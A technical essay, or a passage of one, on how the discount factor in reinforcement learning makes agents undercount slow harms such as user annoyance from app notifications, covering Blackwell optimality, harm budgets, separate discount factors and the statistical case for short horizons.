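Trust has something like a rising harvest cost, because users who distrust an app respond to fewer of its messages. But sending a notification costs almost nothing. If a message costs 0.01 to send and earns one unit from a fully trusting user and proportionally less from others, an agent that considers only today's reward stops only when trust has fallen to 1 percent. Sinn's floor therefore exists here too, but it is too low to protect users.

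The initial size of the stock also matters. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1979) drops the assumption that every extra fish brings the same benefit. In its model, an interest rate above the species' growth potential makes extinction optimal only when the initial stock is small. If the initial stock is large enough, extinction need not be optimal even at an infinite interest rate, because an owner who cares only about today still stops fishing when one more fish is not worth catching, and a large stock can replace the catch.

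Even a patient owner may harvest a small stock to extinction. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, considers a species that dies out below some minimum population. Just above that minimum, the stock grows so slowly that a worthwhile catch is very far in the future. For any positive discount rate, if the stock starts close enough to the minimum, killing off the species is more profitable than waiting, provided that harvesting is still profitable below the minimum. The analogous case for an app is a user who has almost given up on it. A lower discount rate narrows the range of users whom an agent would drive away rather than let recover, but in this model no positive rate eliminates that range.

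The models described so far count the stock as valuable only for what people can take from it or for making the taking cheaper. If it also brings a direct benefit while it exists, conservation becomes much easier to justify. Clark and colleagues added such a benefit in 2010, the value that people place on a species' existence. Munro and Sumaila report that it can restrain a manager who acts for society even when fishing costs don't depend on the stock. Olson and Roy (1996), in *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production*, let the return in each period depend on both the harvest and the stock. Write s for the direct return from one more unit of stock, divided by the return from harvesting one more unit. At a steady stock, their condition for the best plan amounts to

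gamma · (1 + g) · (1 + s) = 1,

where g is the growth produced by the last unit left unharvested. A large enough s can make up for growth that is too slow.

Olson and Roy work through an example of a species that grows by 10 percent when scarce. By their formula, the growth from one extra unit never exceeds 37 percent at any stock size. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the best plan never leads to extinction, and it starts with a ban on harvesting if the stock is low. At 45 percent, the discount rate exceeds the growth from an extra unit at every stock size, but it is still best to conserve any stock above a critical size. At 47 percent, conservation is optimal only from intermediate stocks, and extinction is optimal from lower or higher ones. A large stock reduces the value of leaving more for later, so the owner harvests heavily, and the remaining stock would be so low that harvesting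 all of it is best.

For the app whose users regain trust at 3 percent a day, the condition implies that an agent with gamma = 0.9 starts to preserve trust when holding a unit of it brings about 8 percent of the reward that spending it would. A designer who can measure trust could therefore protect it by rewarding its level directly, without changing gamma.

### How close to 1 is close enough

In the simplest fishery, the owner can tell from the growth rate which discount rates are low enough. A general Markov decision process has no single parameter like this, but there is still a threshold if the numbers of states and actions are finite. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that in such a process, some policy is optimal for every gamma close enough to 1. Such a policy is called *Blackwell-optimal*.

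Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) summarise the proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. The value of a fixed policy from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor, gamma. The difference between two policies' values is therefore either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points. Because there are finitely many policies to compare, there is a value of gamma below 1 above which their ranking no longer changes. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) likewise divides the range of discount factors into a finite number of segments, each with its own best policy.

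The *Blackwell discount factor* is the value of gamma above which every discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. In the one-time choice between quick relief and restraint, it is about 0.984, the point where the best choice changes. For the walking assistant, whose prompt brings a benefit of 1 and a total harm of 2, the best choice changes when the discounted harm reaches 1, half of its total. This happens at a horizon of 21 days, or a gamma of about 0.952.

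These two problems have a single flip each, but others, like the hazard fork, have more. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, an agent chooses once among three options:

- The first pays 1 immediately.
- The second pays nothing, then 6, then minus 8.
- The third pays nothing, then 8/3, then minus 16/9.

Without discounting, the three options total 1, −2 and about 0.89, so the first is best. A discounting agent picks the first option when gamma is below 0.25, the second between 0.25 and 0.5, and the first again above 0.5. At exactly 0.75 the third option ties with the first, so the agent could still wrongly choose the third. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 0.75, even though the first option is already among the best from 0.5 upwards. Grand-Clément and Petrik say that earlier work often overlooked the difference between these two thresholds.

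They also prove that two options are enough to produce any even number of flips, at any chosen values of gamma. A developer who trains an agent at 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 and gets the same policy each time has some evidence, but not proof, that the horizon is long enough, because a slow harm might reverse the choice only at 0.999.

Researchers commonly call an agent with gamma = 0 *myopic*. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, extends the term to any gamma below the point from which a Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. A child who eats candy before bed is behaving optimally at gamma = 0, since the bad night and the fussy day afterwards have no weight.

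Denis's main example is a corridor. An agent can stay at one end and collect a small reward at every step, or walk K steps without reward and then collect 1 at every step. Staying has the higher discounted return whenever the small reward exceeds gamma to the power K. If the small reward is 0.01 and the corridor has 100 steps, walking is better when gamma is above about 0.955. With 1,000 steps, gamma must be above about 0.9954. An assistant faces a similar choice if it has to stay silent for weeks before an irritated user recovers.

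Near the threshold, the two options have almost the same value, so a small estimation error can reverse the choice even when the threshold is known exactly. In the 100-step corridor at gamma = 0.956, staying is worth about 0.23 and walking about 0.25, while the best possible value is about 23. An error of 0.1% of that maximum is enough to make staying look better. Denis shows that a nearly accurate value function at such a gamma may produce a policy that does not have the best long-run average. At gamma = 0.99, staying is worth 1 and walking about 37, so a small error is much less likely to reverse the choice. A designer should therefore set gamma well above the threshold, although a gamma very close to 1 makes learning harder in other ways.

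### Bounds on the Blackwell discount factor

Since nobody knows a new problem's Blackwell discount factor in advance, Grand-Clément and Petrik derived an upper bound for it. They assume that all transition probabilities and rewards are fractions with a common denominator m, and that the numerators of the rewards are no larger than a known limit. The Blackwell discount factor and 1 are then both roots of a polynomial that has whole-number coefficients after rescaling. Number theory gives a minimum distance between two different roots of such a polynomial, so the Blackwell discount factor must be at least that far below 1.

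Any gamma at or above the bound is safe. This is the first guarantee of its kind that needs no assumption about how the states connect, and it yields an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem's description. But the bound can be extremely close to 1. For a problem with two states, probabilities in tenths and a numerator limit of 1, the formula gives about 1 - 4 × 10⁻²⁰. That corresponds to a horizon of about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ steps, which at one step a second is more than fifty times the age of the universe. A computer using ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers rounds that gamma to 1.

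Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, improve on this enormously. Earlier proofs compared every pair of policies, whereas theirs compares only policies that differ in a single state, which leads to much smaller polynomials. For n states, whole-number rewards no larger than W and probabilities with common denominator M, a horizon of

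4 · W · M^(n-1) · C + 1

steps is always enough, where C is the largest number of ways to choose a subset of a fixed size from n + 1 items. The same two-state problem now needs only 121 steps, or a gamma of about 0.992.

The formula still grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states instead of two, the guaranteed horizon is nearly two trillion steps. Better proofs can reduce this only so far, because some problems do have thresholds that close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one in which an agent can repeatedly accept a small loss for a tiny chance of a permanent gain. Reversing the signs gives the same threshold for a more familiar choice, a small benefit with a tiny chance of permanent harm. With ten states and steps that each succeed one time in ten, every attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in the permanent state. If the benefit is 1 and the harm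 is 1 per step forever, the agent needs a horizon of about a billion steps to reject the gamble.

The bound is also awkward for an app because it can depend on how much data the app has collected. Allamigeon and colleagues note that a common denominator M arises naturally when someone estimates probabilities as frequencies in past data. More data usually means a larger M, which pushes the guaranteed gamma towards 1 even if the user's behaviour hasn't changed.

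*Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) defines the threshold as a function of the rewards too, so changing a penalty weight can move it. The threshold can also differ between users. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which is about models that solve reasoning problems, shows that for a finite set of problems, any gamma above the largest individual threshold is high enough for all of them. An app that uses a single gamma would have to set it above the highest threshold among its users.

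A designer with even a rough estimate of the recovery time will usually do better with the counted share than with a general bound. For example, the walking assistant needs a three-week horizon, which can't be derived from a theorem that ignores how its user recovers.

### What the long-run average leaves out

The average criterion needs no threshold, and in the walking example it correctly ranks silence above daily prompts. However, it does not account for harms that happen once.

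Suppose the assistant sends one prompt and then stays silent forever, and the prompt leaves the user worse off by 1 in total. Averaged over 100 days, this loss is 0.01 a day, and over 10,000 days it is 0.0001. In the limit it is zero, so under the average criterion, sending one prompt or even a thousand before going silent is as good as complete silence. As Grand-Clément and Petrik say, the average return does not depend on anything the agent gathers in finite time.

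Long-run averages ignore temporary early harm, which could easily matter when an app treats new users differently. An app that bombards people for their first two weeks and then behaves well has the same long-run average as one that behaves well throughout, if the early harm heals completely. But for users who leave after two months, those two weeks are about a quarter of their experience. A limit on long-run average harm wouldn't prevent this either.

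The criterion also distinguishes oddly sharply between slow-healing and permanent harms. A single harm with a recovery time of 10,000 days, about 27 years, has no effect on the average, but a permanent harm outweighs any one-time benefit that comes with it.

This can be corrected by comparing policies on their *bias*, the expected sum, over all steps, of the reward minus the policy's own long-run average (when rewards cycle, the sum must be smoothed to converge). The bias is 0 for permanent silence and 1 - 2 = -1, the full undiscounted loss, for one prompt followed by silence. A *bias-optimal* policy has the highest bias among the policies with the best average, so it leaves out the prompt.

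When gamma is close to 1, the two quantities fit together in a simple way:

discounted value = H · average + bias + a remainder that shrinks to zero.

As the horizon grows, a difference in average reward eventually outweighs the bias, because the horizon multiplies it. If the averages are equal, the bias determines which policy is better. A discounting agent with a long horizon therefore does not share the blind spot. At gamma = 0.99, it counts 83 percent of the annoyance from a single prompt and values the prompt at about -0.66, so it does not prompt.

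Average and bias optimality are the first two in a sequence of optimality criteria that Arthur Veinott introduced in 1969. Each later criterion breaks ties left by the one before it, and Blackwell-optimal policies satisfy them all. Suppose the cost weight in the walking example is 0.05 instead of 0.1, so that a prompt's total harm exactly equals its benefit. Bias optimality then does not distinguish between sending the prompt and withholding it. A Blackwell-optimal policy sends it, because the benefit comes before the harm and any discounting, however slight, makes the benefit outweigh the harm. Blackwell optimality therefore counts slow harms in full but does not favour caution when total harm and benefit are equal.

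A designer who needs only the best long-run average reward can sometimes use a much shorter horizon. For a problem with 50 states, no randomness and rewards of -1, 0 or 1, the bounds from Allamigeon and colleagues guarantee the best average at a horizon of about 83,000 steps, while their general bound for Blackwell optimality is about 10¹⁵ steps. But the guarantee at the shorter horizon doesn't cover the two-week bombardment, because temporary harm doesn't change the long-run average.

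Learning either kind of policy from experience is still an active research problem. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) is part of this work, and *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* repeats an earlier survey's description of Blackwell optimality as one of the pressing open questions. Grand-Clément and Petrik observe that nearly all recent algorithms for average reward make strong assumptions about how the states connect. They also warn that a slight change in policy can make the average jump. For example, if a policy carries a tiny risk of permanent harm each day, the harm will eventually happen, so the policy's long-run average is that of the harmed state, while a policy with no such risk keeps the better average.

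Feinberg and Huang (2017), in *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs*, show how to turn an average-cost problem into a discounted one if there is a state that the process reaches within a bounded expected time under every policy and from every starting state. A fully healed user would be a natural choice for that state. The walking assistant doesn't meet this condition, because under daily prompts annoyance climbs to 20 units and stays there. If the developer built in regular two-month pauses and counted anything below one unit as healed, the pauses would be long enough to return every user to the same healed state.

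## Harm budgets and separate discount factors

A harm budget usually limits a discounted sum, so the walking assistant's designer has to convert an acceptable level of annoyance into discounted units. A steady cost of x per step has a discounted total of x / (1 - gamma). If the assistant decides daily with gamma = 0.99 and the designer will accept a steady annoyance level of 5, the limit is 5 / (1 - 0.99) = 500. Saldi (2018), in *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, multiplies every discounted cost by 1 - gamma, so its limit is a cost per step.

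### What a discounted budget lets through

A limit of 500 lets annoyance settle above 5 units, because annoyance takes weeks to build up and the discounted sum gives the most weight to the low levels at the start. If an assistant sends prompts at a constant rate from the first day, annoyance can settle at 6 units within the budget. With gamma = 0.9 and a limit of 50, which also corresponds to 5 units a day, annoyance can settle at 16.

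The budget also lets the agent postpone harm. At gamma = 0.99, a cost on day 500 counts for 0.7 percent of the same cost today, so 152 units of annoyance on day 500 use no more of the budget than one unit today. The assistant could stay silent for 120 days and then prompt every morning forever. Annoyance would climb to 20 units, four times the intended level, but the discounted total would be only 498.

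*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adds the remaining budget to the agent's state. When outcomes are certain, its update subtracts the cost of the current step and divides the remainder by gamma. At gamma = 0.99, unspent budget grows by about 1 percent a day and doubles in 69 days. After 120 days without prompting, the assistant's budget has grown from 500 to about 1,670, which is enough to cover the cost of prompting every day from then on (1,664).

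An agent that discounts reward and harm at the same rate neither gains nor loses by waiting, because delaying a prompt shrinks its benefit and its harm by the same factor. In this model, every schedule that uses up the harm budget earns the same discounted reward, so details of the learning algorithm could determine which schedule the user gets. If the designer gives reward a longer horizon than harm, waiting becomes the better plan.

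A limit on discounted cost can rule out a path with a finite total cost while allowing one that incurs costs forever. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes six positions in a row with a goal at the far end. Walking to the goal costs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on successive steps, 15 in total, while turning back costs 1 per step forever. At gamma = 0.9, the discounted cost is 11.4 for walking to the goal and 10 for turning back, so an agent that minimises discounted cost never reaches the goal. A harm budget of 11 would rule out the walk but allow turning back. The walk has the lower discounted cost only when gamma is above about 0.917.

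### Limits on the average, on every continuation and on the peak

Researchers have proposed several limits that do not depend only on a discounted sum from the first day. The table applies four kinds of limit to the walking assistant, each set to match a steady 5 units of annoyance. The "onward" limit applies to the discounted annoyance from any day onwards, whatever happened before.

| Plan | Discounted sum from day 0 at most 500 | Long-run average at most 5 | Onward sum at most 500 on every day | Peak at most 5 |
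|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 silent days, then daily prompts forever | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Three silent years, then a year of daily prompts, repeated | allowed | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Two weeks of daily prompts, then silence | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |

*ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2023) argues for the average limit because discounted costs lead algorithms to policies that are "short-term safe but not long-term". An average limit stops the assistant from putting harm off indefinitely, and it counts slow harm in full as long as the harm keeps recurring. But it doesn't count harm that happens only once, and it doesn't depend on the order in which harms occur, so three quiet years can offset a bad one.

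Agnihotri and colleagues built an algorithm that enforces limits on average harm and compared it with others on simulated control tasks. They trained three of the other algorithms on discounted objectives with gamma = 0.999, then scored all of them by averages over 1,000 steps. In one gathering task their algorithm earned 52.5 and 36.1 percent more reward than two of these three without breaking the limit more often. It broke the limit more on the two most complex tasks than on the simple one, but still did better than the other algorithms. The comparison is weak evidence about whether discounting postpones harm, because gamma = 0.999 gives a horizon of about 1,000 steps, as long as the test itself, and the algorithms also differed in other ways. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) had already shown that an existing method for limits on discounted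 harm could be adapted to limits on average harm, with a bound on how far each update can overshoot the limit.

In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) proposed the onward limit, which requires the expected discounted cost from every reachable history onwards to stay below a threshold that may depend on the current state. Quiet months then don't raise the limit, which is still 500 on day 120 instead of 1,670. The long-run average annoyance also can't exceed 5, because the average of all the onward sums is the average annoyance multiplied by H.

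The onward limit still undercounts slow harm, as any discounted sum does. With gamma = 0.9 and a limit of 50, an existing harm of 5 units stays within the limit whether its recovery time is 100 steps or 1,000, provided the agent adds no more. The limit does prevent accumulation, because any remaining harm counts again in the next day's sum.

Such limits can require the agent to remember its past. In Gan and Mandal's example, the process starts in one of two states with equal probability and moves to a shared third state, where one action produces 1 unit of reward and 1 unit of harm. The limit on harm is 0 for the first starting state and 1 for the second. An agent that sees only the current state must never take the action, but one that remembers where it started can take it whenever it started in the second state, which is half the time. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even a nearly optimal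 policy without memory is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm can do it in general. With memory, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time if the designer tolerates small violations of the limits. The only memory the agent needs is a current target for reward and harm.

For some harms, the worst moment matters more than the total. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) limits the largest single cost along a trajectory. If the cost is the annoyance present each day, this limit prevents both postponement and bursts. But it doesn't limit how long annoyance lasts, so annoyance may stay at 5 forever. If the cost were instead only the one unit of annoyance that each prompt adds, a peak limit of 1 would permit a prompt every day.

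The peak is hard to predict, so Mukhopadhyay and colleagues estimate it with a discounted recursion:

peak value = (1 - gamma) · cost now + gamma · max(cost now, expected peak value at the next step).

This again lets a plan meet the limit by postponing harm. At gamma = 0.99, the recursion gives the plan with 120 silent days a score of 4.98 on day 0, just under the limit of 5, although annoyance later approaches 20. The formal constraint applies only to starting states, but the training algorithm checks the largest value among all the states it has visited, which would catch the later annoyance. The method also allows gamma = 1 for episodes of fixed length.

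Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also show that sometimes no cost weight reproduces a peak limit exactly, even in a problem with two states. An algorithm that enforces the limit by adjusting a multiplier, as many CMDP methods do, can therefore miss the best policy. Their own method tries to reduce whichever is larger, the violation of the limit or the loss of reward divided by a constant. To guarantee a violation of at most 0.1 at gamma = 0.99, the designer must set that constant to at least 1,000.

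### Training on one sum and reporting another

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning already uses two discount factors without calling them that. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five standard algorithms on simulated robots. The implementations learned from discounted estimates, with gamma = 0.99 for both reward and cost in Tetteh and Fleming's own method. The evaluation, however, added up costs without discounting over episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with a budget of 25 per episode. At gamma = 0.99, a steady cost that adds up to 25 over a full episode has a discounted total of about 2.5. A designer who used 25 as the discounted limit would therefore allow a steady cost with an undiscounted total of about 250.

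On a navigation task with hazards, the three algorithms that earned the most reward had average costs of 47 to 52, about twice the budget. A fourth algorithm averaged 19, but the worst 10% of its episodes averaged 139. Averaging over episodes hides these high-cost episodes, just as a discounted sum hides late costs. In Tetteh and Fleming's illustration, a policy with a cost of zero in 90 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten averages 10, well within the budget, even though in an app those ten episodes could be ten different people.

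Discounting probably doesn't explain these overruns. The robots incur a cost only while they are violating a rule, such as a speed limit, so none of the harms heal slowly. Tetteh and Fleming point instead to how rarely the navigation policies produced episodes that were both safe and rewarding. Their method also trains on states from throughout the stored episodes, so a cost at step 500 has plenty of influence on the choice at step 490. This makes postponement less of a problem than the formula for a budget from day 0 suggests. Training on later states would not help with a harm whose recovery time is 1,000 steps, because the agent undercounts that harm from every state.

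*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts reward but puts an undiscounted budget on cost. At runtime, a filter allows only actions whose immediate cost is below a threshold, which depends on the remaining budget and the time left. With a running cost, this filter would not restrain the walking assistant, because a prompt sent today adds no annoyance until tomorrow. For the filter to restrain it, the harm from each prompt would have to be charged up front, when the prompt is sent.

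*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) argues that a discounted limit is a cautious substitute for an undiscounted limit on the probability of a violation, if gamma is high enough and the horizon is short enough. The paper describes part of this argument as heuristic. The argument is hard to apply to slow harms because they need a long horizon.

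### A longer discount factor for harm

The designer could keep gamma at 0.9 for benefits and give harm its own discount factor of 0.99. The weight of harm relative to benefits then grows by a factor of 0.99 / 0.9 = 1.1 with every step. It is 2.6 times its initial value by step 10 and about 117 times by step 50.

For the walking assistant, a prompt on day n brings a benefit of 0.9ⁿ. Its counted harm is 83 percent of its total harm, multiplied by 0.99ⁿ. The agent's plan on day 0 includes the prompt only if the benefit is larger, which gives these results:

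| Total harm of a prompt with benefit 1 | Plan made on day 0 | Behaviour if the agent replans every morning | Best policy without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | prompt for 27 days, then never again | prompt daily | prompt daily |
| 0.8 | prompt for 5 days, then never again | prompt daily | prompt daily |
| 1.1 | prompt once, then never again | prompt daily | never prompt |
| 2 | never prompt | never prompt | never prompt |

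The plans in the first two rows are strange. The assistant plans to skip prompts that are clearly worth sending, only because they are far enough in the future that the discounted harm outweighs the discounted benefit.

Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz worked out much of the theory of such objectives in the 1990s. Their *Mixed Criteria* explains that separate discount factors arise naturally when costs change at unrelated rates, as when the price of computer parts falls at one rate and money loses value at another. Their 1994 paper, *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*, shows that a *stationary* policy, one that ignores how much time has passed, may not come close to the best value. With finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy depends on the step number at first and becomes stationary from some step onwards.

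The term with the longest horizon eventually dominates because the others shrink faster. Carmon (2007) reviews the proof in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*. If we divide the objective at step n by 0.99ⁿ, the harm term keeps its size, while the reward term is multiplied by (0.9 / 0.99)ⁿ and shrinks towards zero. Any action that is not the best for harm alone loses at least some fixed amount on the harm term. Once everything the reward term could still contribute is smaller than this amount, no such action can be worthwhile.

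In the row with a harm of 1.1, a needless prompt adds 0.915 to the counted harm, and the most reward that prompting can bring is 10, the discounted total of a benefit of 1 every day. The reward term falls below 0.915 after 26 days, so the optimal plan must be silent from day 26 at the latest, though it is actually silent from day 1. After the switch, reward only breaks ties between actions with equal counted harm.

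A harm budget with its own discount factor favours early use over postponement. With a factor of 0.9 for reward, 0.99 for annoyance and a budget of 500, each unit of budget yields the most reward if the assistant uses it immediately. The best plan is to prompt every day for 35 days, prompt on the next day with a probability of about 56 percent, and then stay silent forever. Annoyance peaks at about 17 units. This plan has the form that Feinberg and Shwartz derived in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995). If any policy meets the limits, some optimal policy randomises only before a certain step, with at most one extra action per limit, and is fixed from then on. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* (1999) gives an algorithm for computing a policy that minimises one discounted cost subject to a limit on another with a different factor.

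If reward is discounted but harm is scored by its long-run average, there may be no best policy, as Krass, Filar and Sinha (1992) found. Suppose the assistant prompts for N days and then stops. Another day of prompts always adds a little discounted benefit and leaves the long-run average harm at zero, so N + 1 days is better than N, and no stopping day is best. Never stopping is worse, because it raises the average harm to 20 units. Feinberg and Shwartz therefore regard a second discount factor close to 1 as the more natural way to represent a long-term goal.

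### Plans that the agent does not keep

An agent that resets its clock to zero and replans every morning never reaches the later part of its plan. Each day it gives harm the low relative weight that belongs to day 0, sends a prompt and intends to stop soon. A harm budget has the same problem. Once annoyance has reached 20 units, it will use up 336 of the 500 even if the assistant stops sending prompts at once. That leaves 164, enough for about ten more daily prompts, so the assistant plans to send ten and then stop. It makes the same plan the next morning. Every plan meets the limit of 500, but the harm from the resulting behaviour, counted from that day on, comes to 2,000.

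*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes a similar case, the "Procrastinator's Peril". Each day an agent chooses between play, worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00 and playing forever is worth 1.00. Playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20, the most of any plan, so the agent plays today and plans to work tomorrow. But it faces the same choice every day, so it keeps playing and gets only 1.00.

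Pitis proves a general version of this result. The combined preferences should be coherent under uncertainty, should rank tomorrow's actions the same way today as they will tomorrow, and should be indifferent between options that are equally good on every separate objective. If the discount factors can differ, no rule that depends only on the current state satisfies all three conditions.

To fix this, the agent can keep a weight for each objective and multiply it by that objective's discount factor at every step. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 2.70, and playing one more day first is worth 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. Carmon gets the same effect by adding the step number to the state, which turns the problem into an ordinary one with a single discount factor.

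Whether the agent should keep to its plan depends on why the factors differ. If people care less about later play, procrastination harms them by their own standard. Without discounting, though, play earns 0.5 a day and work 0.3, so playing every day is best. Likewise, if a developer chose 0.9 for the assistant's reward only to stabilize training, the 27-day plan is a side effect of that choice, and replanning every morning gives the better result. In the table, replanning goes wrong only when a prompt's total harm is between 1 and 1.2 times its benefit.

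Pitis also has reservations about full commitment, because it lets the preferences of the first day (for an app, the day of installation) govern every later day. One compromise is to reset the weights every N steps. An assistant that plans one prompt followed by silence would then send one prompt every N days. Another is to let the influence of past weights fade gradually.

Differing discount factors can also keep a learning algorithm from converging. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, maximise a discounted reward while keeping the probability of ever entering an error state below a threshold. That probability is an undiscounted sum, so its discount factor is 1. The algorithm starts with the safest policy it can find and gradually raises the weight on reward until the risk in some state crosses the threshold. It searches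 only stationary, deterministic policies, which generally don't include the best policy when the discount factors differ. The estimates may then oscillate.

Their remedy is to discount the risk by the same factor as the reward during learning, and to use a separate estimate of the undiscounted risk to decide when to stop raising the weight. They tested this version and the one with unequal factors on a six-by-six grid, with a reward discount factor of 0.9 and a risk threshold of 13 percent. Both produced the same policy, and the version with unequal factors still stabilised because its learning rate shrank towards zero.

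The remedy only partly solves the problem of slow harms. The undiscounted estimate can show that a policy does too much harm, and the algorithm will then stop giving reward more weight. But the agent still chooses its actions using the discounted estimate, which undercounts slow harm.

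## Why short horizons are used, and how to charge future harm at once

A long enough horizon would remove most of the distortion in how an agent counts slow harm. But developers have good reasons to keep the horizon short, since a short-sighted agent often learns better from limited data and gains less from manipulating people. Such an agent can still account for slow harm if the designer includes that harm in the reward at the moment of action.

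### The statistical case

An agent rarely knows exactly how its world works. It may estimate from data how often each action leads to each state, and then plan as if the estimates were correct. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain why such an agent can do better with a lower gamma than the one that defines its task. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and R, that the task has horizon H_task, and that the agent plans with a shorter horizon H after trying every action n times in every state. With high probability, the loss is then at most the sum of two terms:

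(H_task - H) · R

2 · H² · R · (a factor that shrinks like 1/√n).

The top term is the loss from neglecting distant rewards. The bottom term comes from errors in the estimated model and grows with the square of the planning horizon. Lengthening the horizon from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the bottom term by at least 100, so the agent would need at least 10,000 times as much data to return it to its original size.

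The factor in the bottom term also contains the number of policies that could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities. At gamma = 0, barring ties, the only such policy is to take the highest immediate reward. The number rises with gamma until almost any policy could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities. A planner choosing among so many policies can easily pick one that fits the noise in its data, which statisticians call overfitting.

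Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, scoring every policy at gamma = 0.99. The planner had data from 5 to 50 runs of ten steps each. On average, the best gamma for planning was between about 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with more data.

Many agents learn values directly, without a model. One method is temporal-difference learning, which repeatedly moves a state's value estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) proves that lowering gamma in this method has exactly the same effect as keeping it and adding a regularisation term that penalises squared value estimates, if the rewards and learning rate are suitably rescaled. The penalty's weight is the drop in gamma divided by twice the lower gamma, so a drop from 0.99 to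 0.9 gives a weight of 0.05. The penalty pulls all estimates towards zero, which dampens random errors. On simulated robots, a gamma of around 0.99 gave the best undiscounted return after 200,000 steps of experience, and lower gammas generally did better with fewer steps.

A low gamma can help even when the true goal is an undiscounted sum. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, trained the widely used algorithm PPO on six simulated robot tasks and scored it without discounting. The best gamma for the value estimates was always below 1. Noise explains only part of this. When they gave the value network extra sampled transitions, which should reduce noise, performance dropped sharply on four of the six tasks at gamma = 1, but not at 0.99. They conclude that useful features are also harder for neural networks to learn when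 horizons are long.

How long a horizon developers can use depends on the task. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026), PPO agents trained for 8 billion steps on the dungeon game NetHack scored higher as gamma rose to 0.9995, a horizon of 2,000 steps, but their scores collapsed at higher values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* reports a similar trade-off between covering a long horizon and learning stably. But *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) points out that lowering gamma is not feasible when the task is long and rewards are sparse.

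### When the slow variable is the one that matters

The random problems that Jiang and colleagues used probably had no slow effects. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states out of ten, so the effects of a choice would mostly have disappeared within a few steps. Their bound is too loose to rule out large losses on slower problems. If the task has gamma = 0.99 and the planner uses 0.9, one term of the bound is already 90 · R, while the most any policy could earn is 100 · R.

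Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, prove that planning with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99 produces the same policy as planning at 0.99 in a distorted model. In that model, on about one step in eleven, the next state is drawn from a fixed distribution regardless of the current state or action. For the walking assistant, this means assuming that the user's annoyance jumps to an unrelated level about every eleven days. The distortion affects slow harms far more than fast ones. A harm with a recovery time of 100 steps fades as if its recovery time were 10, while a recovery time of 2 steps shrinks only to 1.8.

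Rathnam and colleagues show that lowering gamma is like adding imaginary observations in proportion to the real ones, here one for every ten. More data therefore does not reduce the distortion, which is as strong after a million days of user records as after a hundred. In their tests, adding a fixed number of imaginary observations, which real data can eventually outweigh, worked better than lowering gamma.

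A small calculation shows how much of the statistical benefit survives. Suppose that a prompt adds one unit of annoyance and that a developer estimates its total harm from pairs of users, only one of whom receives the prompt. For each pair, the developer adds up the daily differences in annoyance, weighted by gamma, gamma² and so on, and then averages over the pairs. A lower gamma misses more of the harm but lets in less noise. If the noise in each daily difference has a standard deviation of 5 units, gamma = 0.9 gives a smaller mean squared error than 0.99 up to these numbers of pairs:

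| Noise | Recovery time of 2 days | Recovery time of 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Independent from day to day | 8,600 pairs | 6 pairs |
| Constant for each pair | 1.9 million pairs | 1,360 pairs |

The short horizon loses its advantage about 1,400 times sooner when the harm is slow. It still has an advantage if users differ persistently and the trial is small, which is realistic for a new app.

However, a developer who knows the recovery time can estimate the harm more accurately by measuring it over the short window and extrapolating. Dividing the estimate at gamma = 0.9 by 0.31, the share of the harm it counts, removes the bias. With 1,000 pairs and constant noise, the typical error is then 4.6 units, compared with 14 for the uncorrected estimate and 16 for the estimate at gamma = 0.99.

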